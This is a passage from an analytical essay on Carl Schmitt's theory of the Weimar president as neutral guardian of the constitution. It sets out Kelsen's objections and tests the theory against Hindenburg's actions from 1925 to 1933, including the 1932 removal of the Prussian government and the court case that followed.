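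Schmitt went on to defend decrees that replaced laws on public finance, which would let a president end a budget deadlock by enacting the budget himself. He denied that this would repeat the Prussian conflict of the 1860s, when a hereditary king had faced an elected parliament, because in the republic the people could judge both the Reichstag and the president.

Schmitt defended this arrangement by pointing out that a Reichstag with a working majority could easily make the president revoke a decree or bring down the chancellor who had countersigned it. If it had no majority, he argued, it had no right to insist that every other part of the state become as helpless as itself. This defence has some force, because the police and pensions still have to be paid, and a chamber that can't pass a budget is in a weak position to object when someone else makes one.

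The weakness is that a chamber unable to agree on a law of its own may still have a majority against a decree. Schmitt says the Reichstag's control is the real limit on the president, but the president could delay an objection by dissolving the chamber. Schmitt also loosened the rule against dissolving it twice for the same cause. He thought it absurd that a second Reichstag without a majority should have a right to four years of paralysis merely because the president had dissolved the first for that reason.

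In 1924 he had given article 48 an even wider reading. The obvious inference from its list of seven rights that the president may suspend is that he may not touch the rest, since there would otherwise be no point in the list. As Vinx explains, Schmitt escaped this inference by distinguishing between suspending a right and infringing it:

- If the president **suspends** a right, it loses its legal force for the time being, and any official may disregard it. Schmitt agreed that only the seven listed rights could be suspended.
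- If the president **infringes** a right, it stays in force, but he makes an exception to it in a particular case. Schmitt held that he could do this to rights that were not on the list, provided that he authorised the measure himself.

Freedom of worship, for example, was not on the list. On Schmitt's reading, the president could not suspend it throughout Germany, but he could close a particular church if he thought rebels were meeting there. A single exception does less harm to a rule than suspending it, but the president could make as many exceptions as he found necessary, and it makes no difference to a congregation locked out of its church that the right is still in force. Vinx notes that Schmitt cited a member of the constituent assembly who thought article 48 would allow even the use of poison gas against unrest.

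Schmitt's 1928 theory explains how someone can guard a constitution while breaking its articles. He distinguished the constitution itself, meaning the people's basic choice of a democratic republic under the rule of law, from the individual provisions in its text. Breaking one provision may therefore protect the choice behind all of them. He also regarded the breadth of article 48 as provisional, since the assembly had expected the Reichstag to pass a statute defining its limits.

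But somebody has to judge whether the basic choice is in danger and what will save it. Vinx points out that people can reasonably disagree about this, and that Schmitt had based his argument against constitutional courts on this kind of disagreement. If a court that settles such a question takes over a decision that belongs to the people, so does a president who settles it. Direct election gives the president a better claim than a judge to speak for the people, but the voters chose him some years earlier and did not vote on this question.

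A president with article 48 powers is therefore a neutral third party only some of the time. He can be one when he writes to Bavaria, calls an election or persuades party leaders to form a cabinet. When he issues a decree in place of a law, he decides the conflict himself, in favour of the chancellor who wants the decree. Even when he only mediates, party leaders are not bargaining with a neutral man, because they know that he can govern without them if they fail to agree.

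### Constant in Schmitt's writings from 1919 to 1931

Schmitt was a determined critic of liberalism, and Constant was one of the liberals he criticised. Dotti (2008), in *La cuestión del poder neutral en Schmitt*, traces the stages by which Schmitt nevertheless came to use Constant as an authority for the president's powers.

*Political Romanticism* (1919) portrays Constant as a romantic who played at politics. According to the book, romantics treat every event as an occasion for their own creativity and never commit themselves to anything. Schmitt's evidence was Constant's comparison of Napoleon to Attila and Genghis Khan, which Schmitt thought had more to do with literary effect than with political judgment. Schmitt didn't mention the neutral power in the book.

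In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt discussed who may act in a state of emergency and wrote that the president's powers under article 48 differed from those of an absolute monarch. For contrast he cited article 14 of the French "Charter of 1815", the article Charles X later used to justify his ordinances of 1830. The Charter dates from 1814, and the constitution of 1815 was the one Constant drafted for Napoleon. Dotti suspects that Schmitt mixed up the dates because he already had Constant in mind, which is possible, though a wrong date is weak evidence for it.

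Schmitt openly changed his position on 15 March 1925, in a newspaper article published shortly after Ebert's death and two weeks before a presidential election. He now praised Constant's idea of an independent mediator who balances the powers of the state without taking over its leadership. He presented Ebert's conduct towards Bavaria as a model and advised voters to choose somebody equally prudent.

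This was also his first departure from Constant, who by 1814 had refused to give the neutral power to an elected head of state. Schmitt was advising voters on their choice of neutral arbiter, a choice they would not have had under Constant's monarchy.

In *Constitutional Theory* (1928), Schmitt came closest to Constant. He wrote that the president could be an "objective man" above the parties, an arbiter who leads them to agree rather than deciding for them. This role is more modest than that of Constant's king, who could dismiss ministers and veto laws. The king also inherited his standing, while Schmitt's president gets his from the people. Dotti quotes Schmitt as calling the president the man whom the people trust, and his election a great acclamation by the German people. But an elected president has to win a political struggle before he takes office.

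Schmitt may have doubted how well this worked in practice. In March 1929 he published the article in which he named the president as guardian of the constitution, but in June he gave a lecture in Berlin titled "The Lack of a *pouvoir neutre* in Present-Day Germany".

Schmitt's 1931 book also extends Constant's idea from conflicts between the powers of the state to conflicts between economic and social groups, and applies it to the whole state as well as to its head. Schmitt is selective about where Constant places the neutral power. He quotes Constant's 1814 wording, which puts the king in the middle of the other powers and so suits Schmitt's claim that the guardian stands beside them. But in 1815 Constant placed the king above them as well.

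Schmitt's most important change is to give the neutral arbiter executive power, which Constant had taken away from the king. Schmitt's president commands the army and can legislate through article 48. He can also suspend the rights to liberty and property, although Constant had warned that an arbiter with arbitrary power over individuals would lose his impartiality.

The two men also wanted their guardian for different purposes. Constant hoped that a balance between the powers would protect individual liberty, while Schmitt wanted to preserve the unity of the people and the state's ability to act. These aims are often compatible, but they conflict when a president has to choose between a citizen's rights and the authority of the state.

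Dotti thinks the two theories have more in common than this suggests. Both men had lived through revolutions and wanted above all to prevent civil war. He reads Constant's king as passive in normal times but holding absolute power in a crisis, which makes Schmitt's president a democratic heir to the same office. In Dotti's view, Schmitt's 1931 book began a further shift, from a neutral power to a democratic dictator who protects the existing constitution, and Schmitt's writings of 1932 completed it.

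Constant and Schmitt both feared civil war, but Constant's king does not have absolute power in a crisis. He has the same powers at all times, to dismiss, dissolve, veto and pardon, and none of them lets him govern by decree. Dotti also sees similarities between article 48 and article 66 of the Additional Act of 1815, but the text he quotes counts against this, because in the event of civil disorder a state of siege could be declared only by law. If the chambers were not sitting, the government could declare one itself, but it had to submit the measure to them as a bill within fifteen days of their return.

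## Kelsen's objections and the replies to them

Kelsen, who had left Austria for the University of Cologne at the end of 1930, answered Schmitt's book in the year it appeared. He published his review in *Die Justiz*, a Berlin law journal that Herrera (1994), in *La polémica Schmitt-Kelsen sobre el guardian de la Constitución*, describes as republican and close to the Social Democrats. Vinx ranks the review among the most incisive criticisms of Schmitt's constitutional theory. Brüning was by then governing through the president's decrees, so the question of who could decide whether those decrees were lawful was a practical one.

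For Kelsen, a constitution limits political power, and guarding it means keeping those who hold power within those limits. *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) quotes the principle he applies, that "no person ought to be judge in his own cause". An office that makes laws or issues decrees is therefore a bad choice for deciding whether they are constitutional.

Vinx points out that guarding a constitution can mean enforcing the rights and rules in its text, or protecting a form of political order against people who want to overthrow it. Kelsen wanted a guardian to enforce the text, while Schmitt mostly wanted one to protect the order. A court can't supply a missing parliamentary majority, and a president who holds the state together may not help a citizen with a complaint about one of his decrees. So an objection that rules out the president as a judge of legality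 may not rule him out as someone who breaks deadlocks.

### A disguise for royal power

Kelsen attacks Schmitt's use of Constant as a precedent. He argues that the neutral monarch was part of nineteenth-century political ideology. Monarchs and their ministers were the people most likely to break the new constitutions, but lawyers who wanted to spare them an effective check could hardly admit that aim. They taught that the monarch himself guarded the constitution. Calling his power neutral made this easier to believe, because it suggested that he was passive. Kelsen considers this supposed passivity an obvious fiction, since the monarch commanded the army, concluded treaties, appointed officials and judges, and could refuse his assent to laws.

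Kelsen (1929), in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, had already described part of the lawyers' method. Once a king accepted a constitution, he needed a parliament to make statutes. One would expect lawyers to have asked at once whether a statute was valid if parliament had not properly agreed to it. Instead they separated the content of a statute, on which king and parliament agreed, from the command to obey it, which came from the king alone. They concluded that a statute was valid once it appeared in the official gazette with his signature, even if parliament had not taken part as the constitution prescribed. They also took his signature as confirmation that the procedure had been correct. Kelsen objected that this gave control to "the one power that is itself most in need of being controlled".

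In 1929 Kelsen explained how the doctrine hid kings' loss of power, and in 1931 how it hid the power they had kept. The two claims are compatible because lawyers could exaggerate the king's part in legislation while playing down his part in government. Both distortions made a court to supervise him seem unnecessary.

This history fits the German lawyers much better than Constant. Constant took executive power away from the king instead of giving it a milder name, and he had first designed the office for a republic. Dotti adds that Constant cared mainly about limiting sovereign power to protect individual liberty, and regarded the form of government and the identity of the head of state as secondary. Even Schmitt agreed that German monarchs had never been neutral. He thought the distinction between reigning and governing had become usable in Germany only with the constitution of 1919.

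The reply shows that Constant did not invent the theory as a disguise, although other people could still use it as one. Brazil's constitution, for example, gave the emperor both the moderating power and control of the executive. But the reply is a weak defense of Schmitt, because Constant escapes Kelsen's objection by separating the arbiter from the executive, and Schmitt recombined them.

### A president who shares in government

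Schmitt claimed that his guardian stands beside the other powers as a neutral third party. Kelsen answered that the president cannot be a third party to a quarrel between the Reichstag and the government, because he belongs to the government's side. He appoints the chancellor, commands the armed forces and issues the decrees that the chancellor wants. Kelsen found it strange that Schmitt borrowed a formula for a passive king while stretching article 48 until the president became master of the state. He remarked that Schmitt's refusal to call this a dictatorship did not reduce the president's power.

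Kelsen also objected on legal grounds. Schmitt claimed to describe the constitution in force, not to propose a reform, but article 19 gave constitutional disputes, within limits, to the *Staatsgerichtshof*. According to Górnisiewicz, Kelsen thought that Schmitt could identify the president as guardian instead only by using Constant's formula. Schmitt also relied on the president's oath, but this doesn't set the president apart, because article 176 required every public official and soldier to swear an oath to the constitution.

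Dotti shows that Schmitt had prepared an answer to the charge of partisanship in 1928. Schmitt argued that if the president were a second political leader alongside the chancellor and the Reichstag, he would keep clashing with them, and voters would have to decide between the two sides in repeated referendums. The president therefore had to leave daily government to the ministers and hold his powers in reserve. Dotti describes this neutrality as a limit that the holder of sovereign power sets for himself. On this view, having a power does not make the president a party to every quarrel in which he might use it.

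This works if crises are short and rare. A president who signs one emergency decree a year can plausibly go back to being an arbiter afterwards. But even Ebert, Schmitt's model of restraint, invoked article 48 more than a hundred times, and by 1931 the government was regularly using decrees to make law on taxes, wages and public spending. Self-restraint also doesn't explain why the president in particular should be the guardian. A parliamentary majority could promise to restrain itself too, and Schmitt would not have accepted that promise.

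### Judging his own decrees

Schmitt believed that the main threat to constitutions had moved from the king's government to parliament. Without that belief, it would make little sense to choose the president, who signs the government's decrees, as guardian. Górnisiewicz reports Kelsen's reply that Schmitt was playing down violations by the president and the government, although the main constitutional dispute in Germany was about whether their measures under article 48 were lawful. Kelsen's experience in Austria supported this reply, since the constitutional court there had come into conflict with the government, not parliament.

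Suppose the president has put a budget into force by decree, and the Reichstag objects that article 48 does not cover this because a missing budget is not a threat to public security. If the president is the guardian of the constitution, he rules on the complaint against his own decree, advised by the chancellor who asked for it. He could get the answer wrong without being dishonest, because he had already persuaded himself that the decree was necessary when he signed it, and ruling against it would mean admitting that he had broken the constitution.

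A defender of Schmitt can point out that every final authority judges its own cause at some point. A constitutional court that hears a dispute about its own jurisdiction decides how much power it has, as Brazil's Supreme Court did in 2024 when it confirmed that final authority belonged to judges rather than soldiers. If the principle against judging one's own cause ruled out every such case, no constitution could have a final authority.

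Kelsen's principle therefore can't be absolute, but it is still useful for comparing possible guardians. A court sometimes rules on its own powers, but most of its cases concern laws and decrees that others made. It also gains little by annulling a decree, because it cannot issue another in its place. In 1931 the president would have been judging his own acts in most of the important disputes, and each ruling in his own favour would have left him free to keep legislating.

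### Confidence moved from parliament to the president

Kelsen applied the principle to parliaments too. Górnisiewicz writes that Kelsen thought it naive to expect a parliament to repeal its own unconstitutional laws, because parliaments see themselves as free to make law and forget that they are also applying a constitution. Schmitt distrusted parliaments at least as much, but Vinx argues that he repeated their defenders' mistake. Nineteenth-century liberals had trusted an elected assembly to respect everyone's rights, provided that it passed general laws and officials obeyed them. Schmitt showed that they had no good reason for this confidence, then placed the same confidence in the head of the executive because the people had elected him.

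Vinx's evidence is what Schmitt wrote about individual rights. Schmitt complained that the Weimar constitution let ordinary statutes restrict the classic liberties, while it gave firmer protection to a civil servant's right to see his personnel file. He wanted to protect the basic liberties even from a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Yet he allowed the president to override almost any of them in an emergency. Vinx asks why it was so important to protect rights against the legislature if the executive could disregard them. His explanation is that Schmitt wanted to empower an executive that was more reliably conservative than parliament or the courts.

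Schmitt could answer that the two dangers differ because a legislature can abolish a right permanently, whereas an emergency measure suspends it until the crisis is over. He also wanted his president to save the existing constitution, not to write a new one. This answer would meet the objection if someone other than the president decided when the crisis was over.

Vinx also discusses a newer defence of strong presidents. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that legal control of the executive in a crisis always comes too late, but that public opinion restrains a president who needs continuing political support. Vinx replies that a president who depends on the majority has little reason to be impartial towards minorities it dislikes, and that these minorities may stop using their political rights if they fear he will treat them as enemies.

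### Elected by the whole people, with help from parties

Schmitt derived much of the president's independence from his election by the whole people. Kelsen answered that a majority elects the president, or sometimes only the largest minority, but never the whole people. In 1925, for example, Hindenburg won the second ballot with less than half the vote. Górnisiewicz adds that Kelsen doubted a president would escape the influence of the party that helped to elect him, and asked what would prevent the election of a "party-comrade". Kelsen granted that a popular vote may be a democratic way to fill the office, but he saw little in it to make the winner independent. Although he considered the neutral monarch a fiction, he found a neutral head of state more believable in a hereditary monarchy.

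The two kinds of election, however, made deputies and presidents dependent on different people. Under Germany's list system, a party won roughly one seat for every 60,000 votes, and its officials decided who was high enough on the list to get one. A deputy therefore depended on those officials and could ignore everyone outside the party's electorate. A presidential candidate needed votes from the supporters of several parties, because no party ever won half the vote in a Reichstag election, and once he was in office, no party committee could drop him from a list.

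So the president probably owes less to any single party than a deputy does, but he still owes his office to an alliance formed to defeat another. If a later conflict divides the country along the same line, nearly half the voters will have opposed the man who is now the arbiter. He also has his own future to consider, since he may stand for a second term. A constitution could limit him to one term, but he would still remember who had supported him.

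Kelsen claimed only that the president had no better guarantee of independence than the judges of a constitutional court, so he did not have to prove that every president would be a partisan. Schmitt had called such a court undemocratic, and Kelsen replied that parliament or the president could choose its members, which would give them democratic legitimacy too.

### A people with more than one will

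Even a president who owed nothing to any party would need something to represent. For Schmitt this was the unity of the German people, which he thought the parties in the Reichstag were destroying. Kelsen accepted unity in a formal sense, since one legal order applied to everybody in Germany. But whether Germans also shared the same interests was a question of fact, and according to Górnisiewicz, Kelsen complained that Schmitt offered no sociological analysis to support the claim. Schmitt instead described a president who preserves unity and a parliament that constantly upsets it, which Kelsen compared to the myth of Ormuzd and Ahriman, the good and evil spirits of ancient Persian religion.

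Kelsen also accused Schmitt of contradicting himself. Schmitt wrote that society had taken over the state and was turning it into a "total state", in which every social question became a matter for government, but also that organised groups were pulling the state apart. Kelsen argued that if society has taken over the state, parliament is one of the bodies through which society rules, so it is unclear why the state needs protection from it. He added that if rival groups are still pulling the state apart, it isn't total yet. This criticism is weaker than the complaint about evidence, because a government can interfere in everything and still be divided about what to do.

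Kelsen's alternative to a single will was compromise. In Herrera's account, Kelsen thought parties in a parliament reach a settlement by putting off what divides them for the sake of what unites them. He saw parliament as a fair picture of a society split unequally into two classes. In his view, the middle classes began to favour replacing parliament with a chamber of occupational groups when the workers looked likely to win a majority.

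Schmitt has a point here, because compromise requires parties willing to make one. After the September 1930 election, the National Socialists and the Communists, who both wanted to end the republic, held almost a third of the seats in the Reichstag. Schmitt's argument also doesn't require Germans to agree about everything. It may be enough that most of them want the state to keep working while the parties quarrel.

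But a president can learn little from this shared interest about what to do next. Even if everyone wants a budget, he still has to choose between raising taxes on wages, cutting unemployment benefit and taxing large fortunes, and whatever he chooses, he sides with some Germans against others.

This difficulty is central to Korsch's objection that a stronger state would sharpen class conflict. He thought the conflict came from the way the economy was organised, so strengthening the head of state could not remove it. He already called the total state fascist, and wrote that Schmitt was awaiting it as uncritically as the liberal middle class had once awaited its constitutional state.

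Korsch's argument is more radical than Kelsen's and would also apply to Kelsen's court. Judges who enforce a constitution that protects private property take a side in a conflict about property, however independent they are. The argument depends on his belief that class conflict allows no lasting compromise, but several countries have since kept settlements on wages and welfare for decades.

### Courts decide politically too

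Schmitt objected to making a court the guardian of the constitution because constitutions seldom give judges a definite rule to apply. He attributed this to the compromises between opposed groups that produce constitutions, and concluded that having judges decide constitutional disputes makes the courts political without making politics more lawful.

Kelsen agreed with part of this. According to Górnisiewicz, Kelsen held that statutes and judgments are both political and differ only in degree, because a legislator who lets judges weigh conflicting interests gives them some power to make law. He reminded Schmitt that Schmitt himself, in a 1912 book, had found an element of pure decision in court rulings. Kelsen also rejected the idea that a court's work ends where the meaning of a rule becomes doubtful, since people go to court largely because they disagree about what a rule means.

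Kelsen also did not expect judges to be free of party sympathies. Górnisiewicz quotes a proposal from 1929 for cases where the danger of hidden party influence is especially large. Parliament would elect some of the judges in proportion to party strength, and experts would take the other seats. The experts could then concentrate on the law, because other members would openly look after political interests. Kelsen also warned against vague constitutional appeals to justice or morality, since a court could use them to take over power that belonged to parliament.

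Kelsen therefore did not claim that his court would stand above politics. Its party members would be neutral only in the sense that Schmitt called parity, and all its judges would be independent because neither the government nor parliament could give them orders. The fact that every guardian decides politically does not justify choosing the president, because Kelsen preferred a court mainly on the ground that judges have no other part in governing. A judge who reviews an emergency decree, for example, did not issue it and does not command the soldiers who enforce it.

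Like Sieyès's jury, the court can do nothing about a budget deadlock in which nobody has broken a rule, and Kelsen offered little beyond the hope that the parties would compromise. The obvious way out is to dissolve the chamber, and somebody has to hold that power. The principle that no one should judge his own cause does not rule out giving it to a head of state, as long as he cannot also legislate by decree between the dissolution and the election.

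### The president as a mediator

Dotti's defence of Schmitt is most persuasive when the problem is deadlock. He reads Schmitt as trying to protect the republic while loyal parties were paralysing the Reichstag and hostile parties were using the republic's own laws to undermine it. The mediating president of Schmitt's writings from 1925 to 1928 suits this purpose because he keeps his emergency powers for when persuasion fails. A president can also respond to a danger at once, while judges usually rule after the event, a practical advantage that Schmitt stressed in his case against courts.

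A president who only mediates makes no rulings, so he is not judging his own cause. But he still owes his office to the parties that elected him, and some of the leaders he brings together will have campaigned against him.

Dotti sees an early sign of Schmitt's later shift towards presidential dictatorship in a note in the 1931 book. The note concerns a draft constitution that the Spanish government published in 1929, under the dictatorship of Miguel Primo de Rivera. Schmitt called the draft an interesting attempt to link the king's moderating function with a council independent of the parties. Dotti adds that Schmitt meant presidential dictatorship to protect the republic, mainly against the revolutionary left and to a lesser degree against the National Socialists.

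Kelsen did not treat Schmitt as an enemy of the republic in 1931. Herrera observes that Kelsen had been much harsher about another constitutional theorist, Rudolf Smend, whom he accused of writing a defense of dictatorship. According to Górnisiewicz, Kelsen even gave political support to the attempt to strengthen the president, presumably because he hoped it would stop the Nazis or prevent a civil war, but he objected to Schmitt's presenting it as legal science. In 1942 Kelsen wrote that the abuse of article 48 had destroyed democracy in the Weimar Republic and prepared the way for the Nazis to take power.

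## Hindenburg as a test of the neutral president

The Weimar Republic had two presidents. The national assembly chose Ebert in 1919, and the people elected Paul von Hindenburg, who served from 1925 until his death in 1934. Hindenburg is therefore the only German case for testing Schmitt's theory of a neutral president with a mandate from the whole people.

### The elections of 1925 and 1932

In 1925 Hindenburg was a retired field marshal of 77 and a monarchist. He did not stand in the first ballot. Karl Jarres, the candidate of the main right-wing parties, won 38.8 per cent of the vote, and the Social Democrat Otto Braun won 29.0. For the second ballot the Social Democrats backed Wilhelm Marx of the Catholic Centre Party in return for the Centre's support for Braun as prime minister of Prussia. The right replaced Jarres with Hindenburg, who asked the exiled emperor for his approval before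 accepting. His supporters presented him as a man above party politics, although he was a candidate only because several parties needed somebody who could beat Marx. He won by about 900,000 votes.

In 1932 he stood again, this time against Adolf Hitler. The second ballots of the two elections compare as follows:

| | April 1925 | April 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg | 48.3%, with the backing of the German Nationalists, the right-wing liberals, the Bavarian People's Party and the Nazis | 53.0%, with the backing of the Social Democrats, the Centre, both liberal parties and the Bavarian People's Party |
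| Main opponent | Marx, 45.3%, with the backing of the Centre, the Social Democrats and the left-wing liberals | Hitler, 36.8%, with the backing of the Nazis and the main farmers' league |
| Ernst Thälmann (Communist) | 6.4% | 10.2% |

There are no reliable opinion polls from these years, so Falter (2013), in *The Two Hindenburg Elections of 1925 and 1932*, compared the results in 831 districts. On the second ballot of 1932, Hitler won 19 per cent of eligible voters in the fifth of districts where Hindenburg had done worst in 1925, and 46 per cent in the fifth where Hindenburg had done best. Falter estimates that about half of Hindenburg's 1925 voters chose Hitler on the first ballot of 1932 and only a fifth stayed with Hindenburg. He warns that such estimates depend on assumptions nobody can fully check, but the regional results are consistent with his. Between the two second ballots, Hindenburg's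 share fell from 71 to 41 per cent in rural, Protestant Pomerania and rose from 23 to 68 per cent around Catholic Cologne. Bavaria was the main exception, because its largest party backed him both times.

This reversal could count in Schmitt's favour. Each half of the country had now elected Hindenburg once, and he had partly earned the trust of his former opponents. In 1928 he appointed a Social Democratic chancellor, Hermann Müller, and in 1930 he signed a new agreement on war reparations that his nationalist friends had begged him to reject. But most of his new supporters voted for him because nobody else could beat Hitler. Hindenburg disliked owing his office to Social Democrats and Catholics, and he held it against Brüning, who had campaigned hard for him.

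Hindenburg acted against the parties that had elected him, although Kelsen had expected a president to favour such parties. Within four months of the vote he had forced out Brüning, who belonged to the Centre, and authorised the removal of Braun's government in Prussia. So Schmitt was right that a popular vote could make a president independent of parties, at least of those that had just elected him. This independence left Hindenburg free to follow his own convictions and the advice of his friends.

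### The people around the president

Only a few people had regular access to Hindenburg. Otto Meissner ran his office, as he had run Ebert's. Hindenburg's son Oskar was his military aide, and General Kurt von Schleicher, who handled the army's dealings with politicians, had served in the same regiment as Oskar. Vita (2017), in *¿Quién debe ser el guardián de la Constitución?*, writes that age and poor health made the president depend heavily on this circle, which steered him towards Franz von Papen as chancellor in 1932 and later towards Hitler. Hindenburg may have made more of these decisions himself than Vita suggests, but he heard mostly from soldiers, officials and landowners who shared his dislike of the left.

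He was also a landowner. For his eightieth birthday in 1927, industrialists and estate owners had bought him Neudeck, an East Prussian estate that had once belonged to his family. They registered it in his son Oskar's name, which would save inheritance tax. Constant had wanted an arbiter with nothing to gain from either side, but Hindenburg now had property and neighbours in a region where farming depended on public money, and he owed gratitude to the people who had bought him the estate.

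Many estates east of the Elbe were close to bankruptcy, and the federal government ran a programme called *Osthilfe* ("aid to the east") to reduce their debts. In May 1932 Brüning's ministers drafted a decree that would let the state take over estates too indebted to save and divide them among settlers. Landowners denounced the plan as a form of Bolshevism, and some complained to Hindenburg, who was staying at Neudeck. He objected to the draft, and on 29 May he told Brüning he would sign no more emergency decrees for him. Brüning resigned the next day.

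The estates were only one reason for Brüning's dismissal. Schleicher also wanted a government further to the right that the Nazis would tolerate. Neither reason had anything to do with settling a conflict between the powers of the state. The Reichstag had rejected a motion of no confidence in Brüning earlier that month, and Vinx notes that his lack of a majority was not why he fell. Hindenburg used the neutral king's power of dismissal when there was no deadlock to break. Schmitt had complained that organised interests controlled parliament, but here an organised interest got what it wanted by going to the president's house.

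### The removal of the Prussian government

Prussia covered about half of Germany and contained most of its people. Braun's coalition of Social Democrats, Centre and left-wing liberals lost its majority there in April 1932, two weeks after the presidential election. The Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats and the Communists 57, so together they could block any government, but they would not form one. Just before the Prussian election, the coalition had changed the rules so that a new prime minister needed more than half the votes in parliament rather than just the most. No candidate could get a majority, so Braun stayed on as a caretaker.

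Papen, who had replaced Brüning, wanted the Nazis to tolerate his government too. In June he got Hindenburg to lift the ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force, and street fighting increased. On 17 July some 7,000 Nazis marched through a Communist district of Altona, a Prussian town beside Hamburg, and 18 people died. Three days later Papen dismissed the Prussian ministers.

Papen used a decree that Hindenburg had signed on 14 July and left undated so that Papen could choose the day. The deaths in Altona came after the signing, so they cannot have been Hindenburg's reason for it, though they gave Papen a reason to act.

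The decree made Chancellor Papen federal commissioner for Prussia. He could remove its ministers, take over the prime minister's duties and put other commissioners in charge of the ministries. Hindenburg relied on two paragraphs of article 48, one for states that failed in their duties and one for threats to public order, but he did not say which duty Prussia had broken. Papen explained the measure on the radio the same day, accusing the Prussian government of lacking the will to fight the Communists.

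In Vinx's account, the real aim was to take Germany's largest state away from the Social Democrats and give its executive power to the conservative federal government. The move came eleven days before the Reichstag election and was also a concession to the Nazis, who would have less trouble from the Prussian police.

A neutral president might also have intervened in Prussia. The violence was real, and the state parliament could neither support the government nor replace it. Brüning had considered putting a federal commissioner in charge of the Prussian police, partly to keep the force out of Nazi hands, and some of Braun's colleagues were open to the idea. Hindenburg's decree was partisan because of how he went about it. He had helped to cause the disorder by lifting the ban on the SA. He did not hear the Prussian ministers before he signed. He let Papen, the chancellor and their opponent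 in the dispute, remove all of them and assume their powers, not just take over their police.

Hindenburg may have believed Papen's account of a state sliding into civil war. If so, he acted in good faith but was still partial, because he had taken his facts from only one side.

### Prussia against the Reich

The Prussian government took the case to the *Staatsgerichtshof*, the tribunal for disputes between the federation and the states, rather than resist by force. The Social Democratic and Centre groups in the Prussian parliament joined the case, as did the states of Bavaria and Baden, which feared the same treatment. On 25 July the judges declined to restrain the commissioner while the case was pending, and in October they heard arguments.

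Schmitt had learned of the coup from the newspapers. Vita reports that Schleicher, now minister of defence, insisted on hiring him for the government's legal team. On 1 August, more than two months before the hearings, Schmitt published an article defending the decree in the *Deutsche Juristen-Zeitung*, a leading law journal.

In court he argued that the party groups had no right to sue and that a deposed government could not speak for Prussia. His main argument used the theory of the neutral president:

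1. Somebody has to decide which parties are enemies of the constitution and may lose their equal chance of winning power.
2. One party cannot decide this about another, so the Social Democrats could not judge the Nazis.
3. A court cannot decide it either, because the question is political.
4. The decision therefore belongs to the president, who is a neutral force.

He added that Hindenburg had protected Prussia's independence, since the real threat to it came from the parties.

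The second step is partly persuasive. The Prussian ministers commanded the police who watched their rivals' marches and meetings, and they had an election to fight. But the same reasoning disqualifies Papen, who was seeking the support of one of the parties concerned. The government's lawyers also accused Prussia of favouring the Communists over the Nazis, so the legal dispute closely followed the political one. In the last step, Schmitt assumed that the president was neutral, but the other side's complaint was that he had not been.

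Hermann Heller, who represented the Social Democratic group, made this complaint most directly when he told the judges that the decree had come out of Papen's negotiations with the Nazis. Heller accepted that a president could use article 48 against a state, but he thought its use had legal limits that judges could check. In a newspaper article in August he had argued that the disorder was no worse in Prussia than elsewhere, and that the Prussian government was willing and able to deal with it. The federal government also had milder remedies, such as calling a hearing or using article 15, which let it ask a state to correct its failings and let either side take a disagreement to court.

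Heller's test is useful for judging neutrality as well as legality. An arbiter who wants only to restore order should prefer the mildest measure that works, whereas someone who wants one side to win has a reason to go further.

The judges gave their decision on 25 October 1932. It had four main parts:

- **Prussia's duties.** The government had not proved that Prussia had broken any, so the first paragraph of article 48 did not apply.
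- **Public order.** The danger was obvious, so the president could transfer the ministers' executive powers to a commissioner under the second paragraph.
- **Motive.** The plaintiffs had not proved that the intervention came from an agreement with the Nazis.
- **Representation.** The commissioner could not represent Prussia in the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, or in its dealings with its own parliament and with other states. That right stayed with Braun's ministers.

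Scholars disagree about whether the judges allowed the change to be permanent. Vinx writes that they denied the federal government any power to depose the ministers permanently, while Vita thinks the judgment could be read as allowing this. The judgment's wording supports Vinx, because it let the commissioner take over the ministers' powers only temporarily. In practice the distinction hardly mattered, since Papen kept control of the police and the civil service, leaving Braun with only a title and a vote in the Reichsrat.

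The judges asked whether the plaintiffs had proved an improper motive. They did not find that Hindenburg was impartial, so the judgment doesn't vindicate Schmitt's picture of the president. Schmitt saw the outcome as a defeat because he had wanted the court to leave the matter alone.

Kelsen criticised the decision from the other side, because he thought the judges had doubted parts of the decree in their reasons without annulling it. According to Vita, he also rejected the idea that Hindenburg's election by all Germans made the decree democratic, because Prussians had a right to govern themselves within the federation and a national vote could not exercise it for them. This is a good answer to Schmitt, because a president who speaks for the national majority is not obviously neutral between that majority and a state with its own elected parliament.

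Kelsen also asked how anyone could expect the president, who had to enforce the tribunal's judgments, to carry out one against himself. Vita mentions a more hopeful view from the historian Hans Mommsen, who thought the ruling kept Hindenburg within the constitution afterwards. The ruling did not restrain him beyond 6 February 1933, when he signed another decree that took away the powers the judges had left to Braun's ministers.

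### Different answers to the same request

Another test of an arbiter is whether he treats similar requests alike. In March 1930, as the coalition of the Social Democratic chancellor, Müller, was breaking up over unemployment insurance, Hindenburg would not let him govern by emergency decree. Within days Hindenburg had promised this power to Brüning, whose cabinet contained no Social Democrats.

In September 1932 the Reichstag voted against Papen's government by 512 to 42. Hindenburg dissolved the chamber and stated in the order that he did so because it might demand the repeal of one of his decrees. Schmitt had thought this kind of majority a sufficient check on the president, but Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag before it could use its majority to check him.

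The clearest comparison comes from January 1933, when Schleicher, chancellor since December, asked to dissolve the Reichstag. Hindenburg refused on 28 January, appointed Hitler two days later, and granted Hitler a dissolution on 1 February. The refusal is defensible because Schleicher had earlier proposed delaying the next election beyond the sixty days the constitution allowed. But Hindenburg had been willing to allow Papen the same delay in August 1932.

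Appointing the leader of the largest party can be a neutral act, and Hitler led the largest party. But in November Hindenburg had told him that he could form a government only if he found a majority in the Reichstag. The January cabinet had no majority either, since the Nazis and their German Nationalist allies held 247 of 584 seats. The difference in January was the advice Hindenburg was getting. Papen, Meissner and Oskar now favoured Hitler, and landowners were angry with Schleicher while a Reichstag committee looked into the misuse of *Osthilfe* money.

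On 27 February a fire destroyed the Reichstag chamber. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended all seven basic rights listed in article 48 and let the federal government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order. With an election due on 5 March, the president had given one of the competing parties the power to arrest its opponents and close their newspapers without a court order. Arbitrary power given to an arbiter had ended up with the ministers, as Constant had warned it could.

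### What Schmitt wanted

Schmitt defended the coup in Prussia, and within six months of the coup Hitler was in power. Scholars still dispute whether Schmitt had been trying to keep Hitler out.

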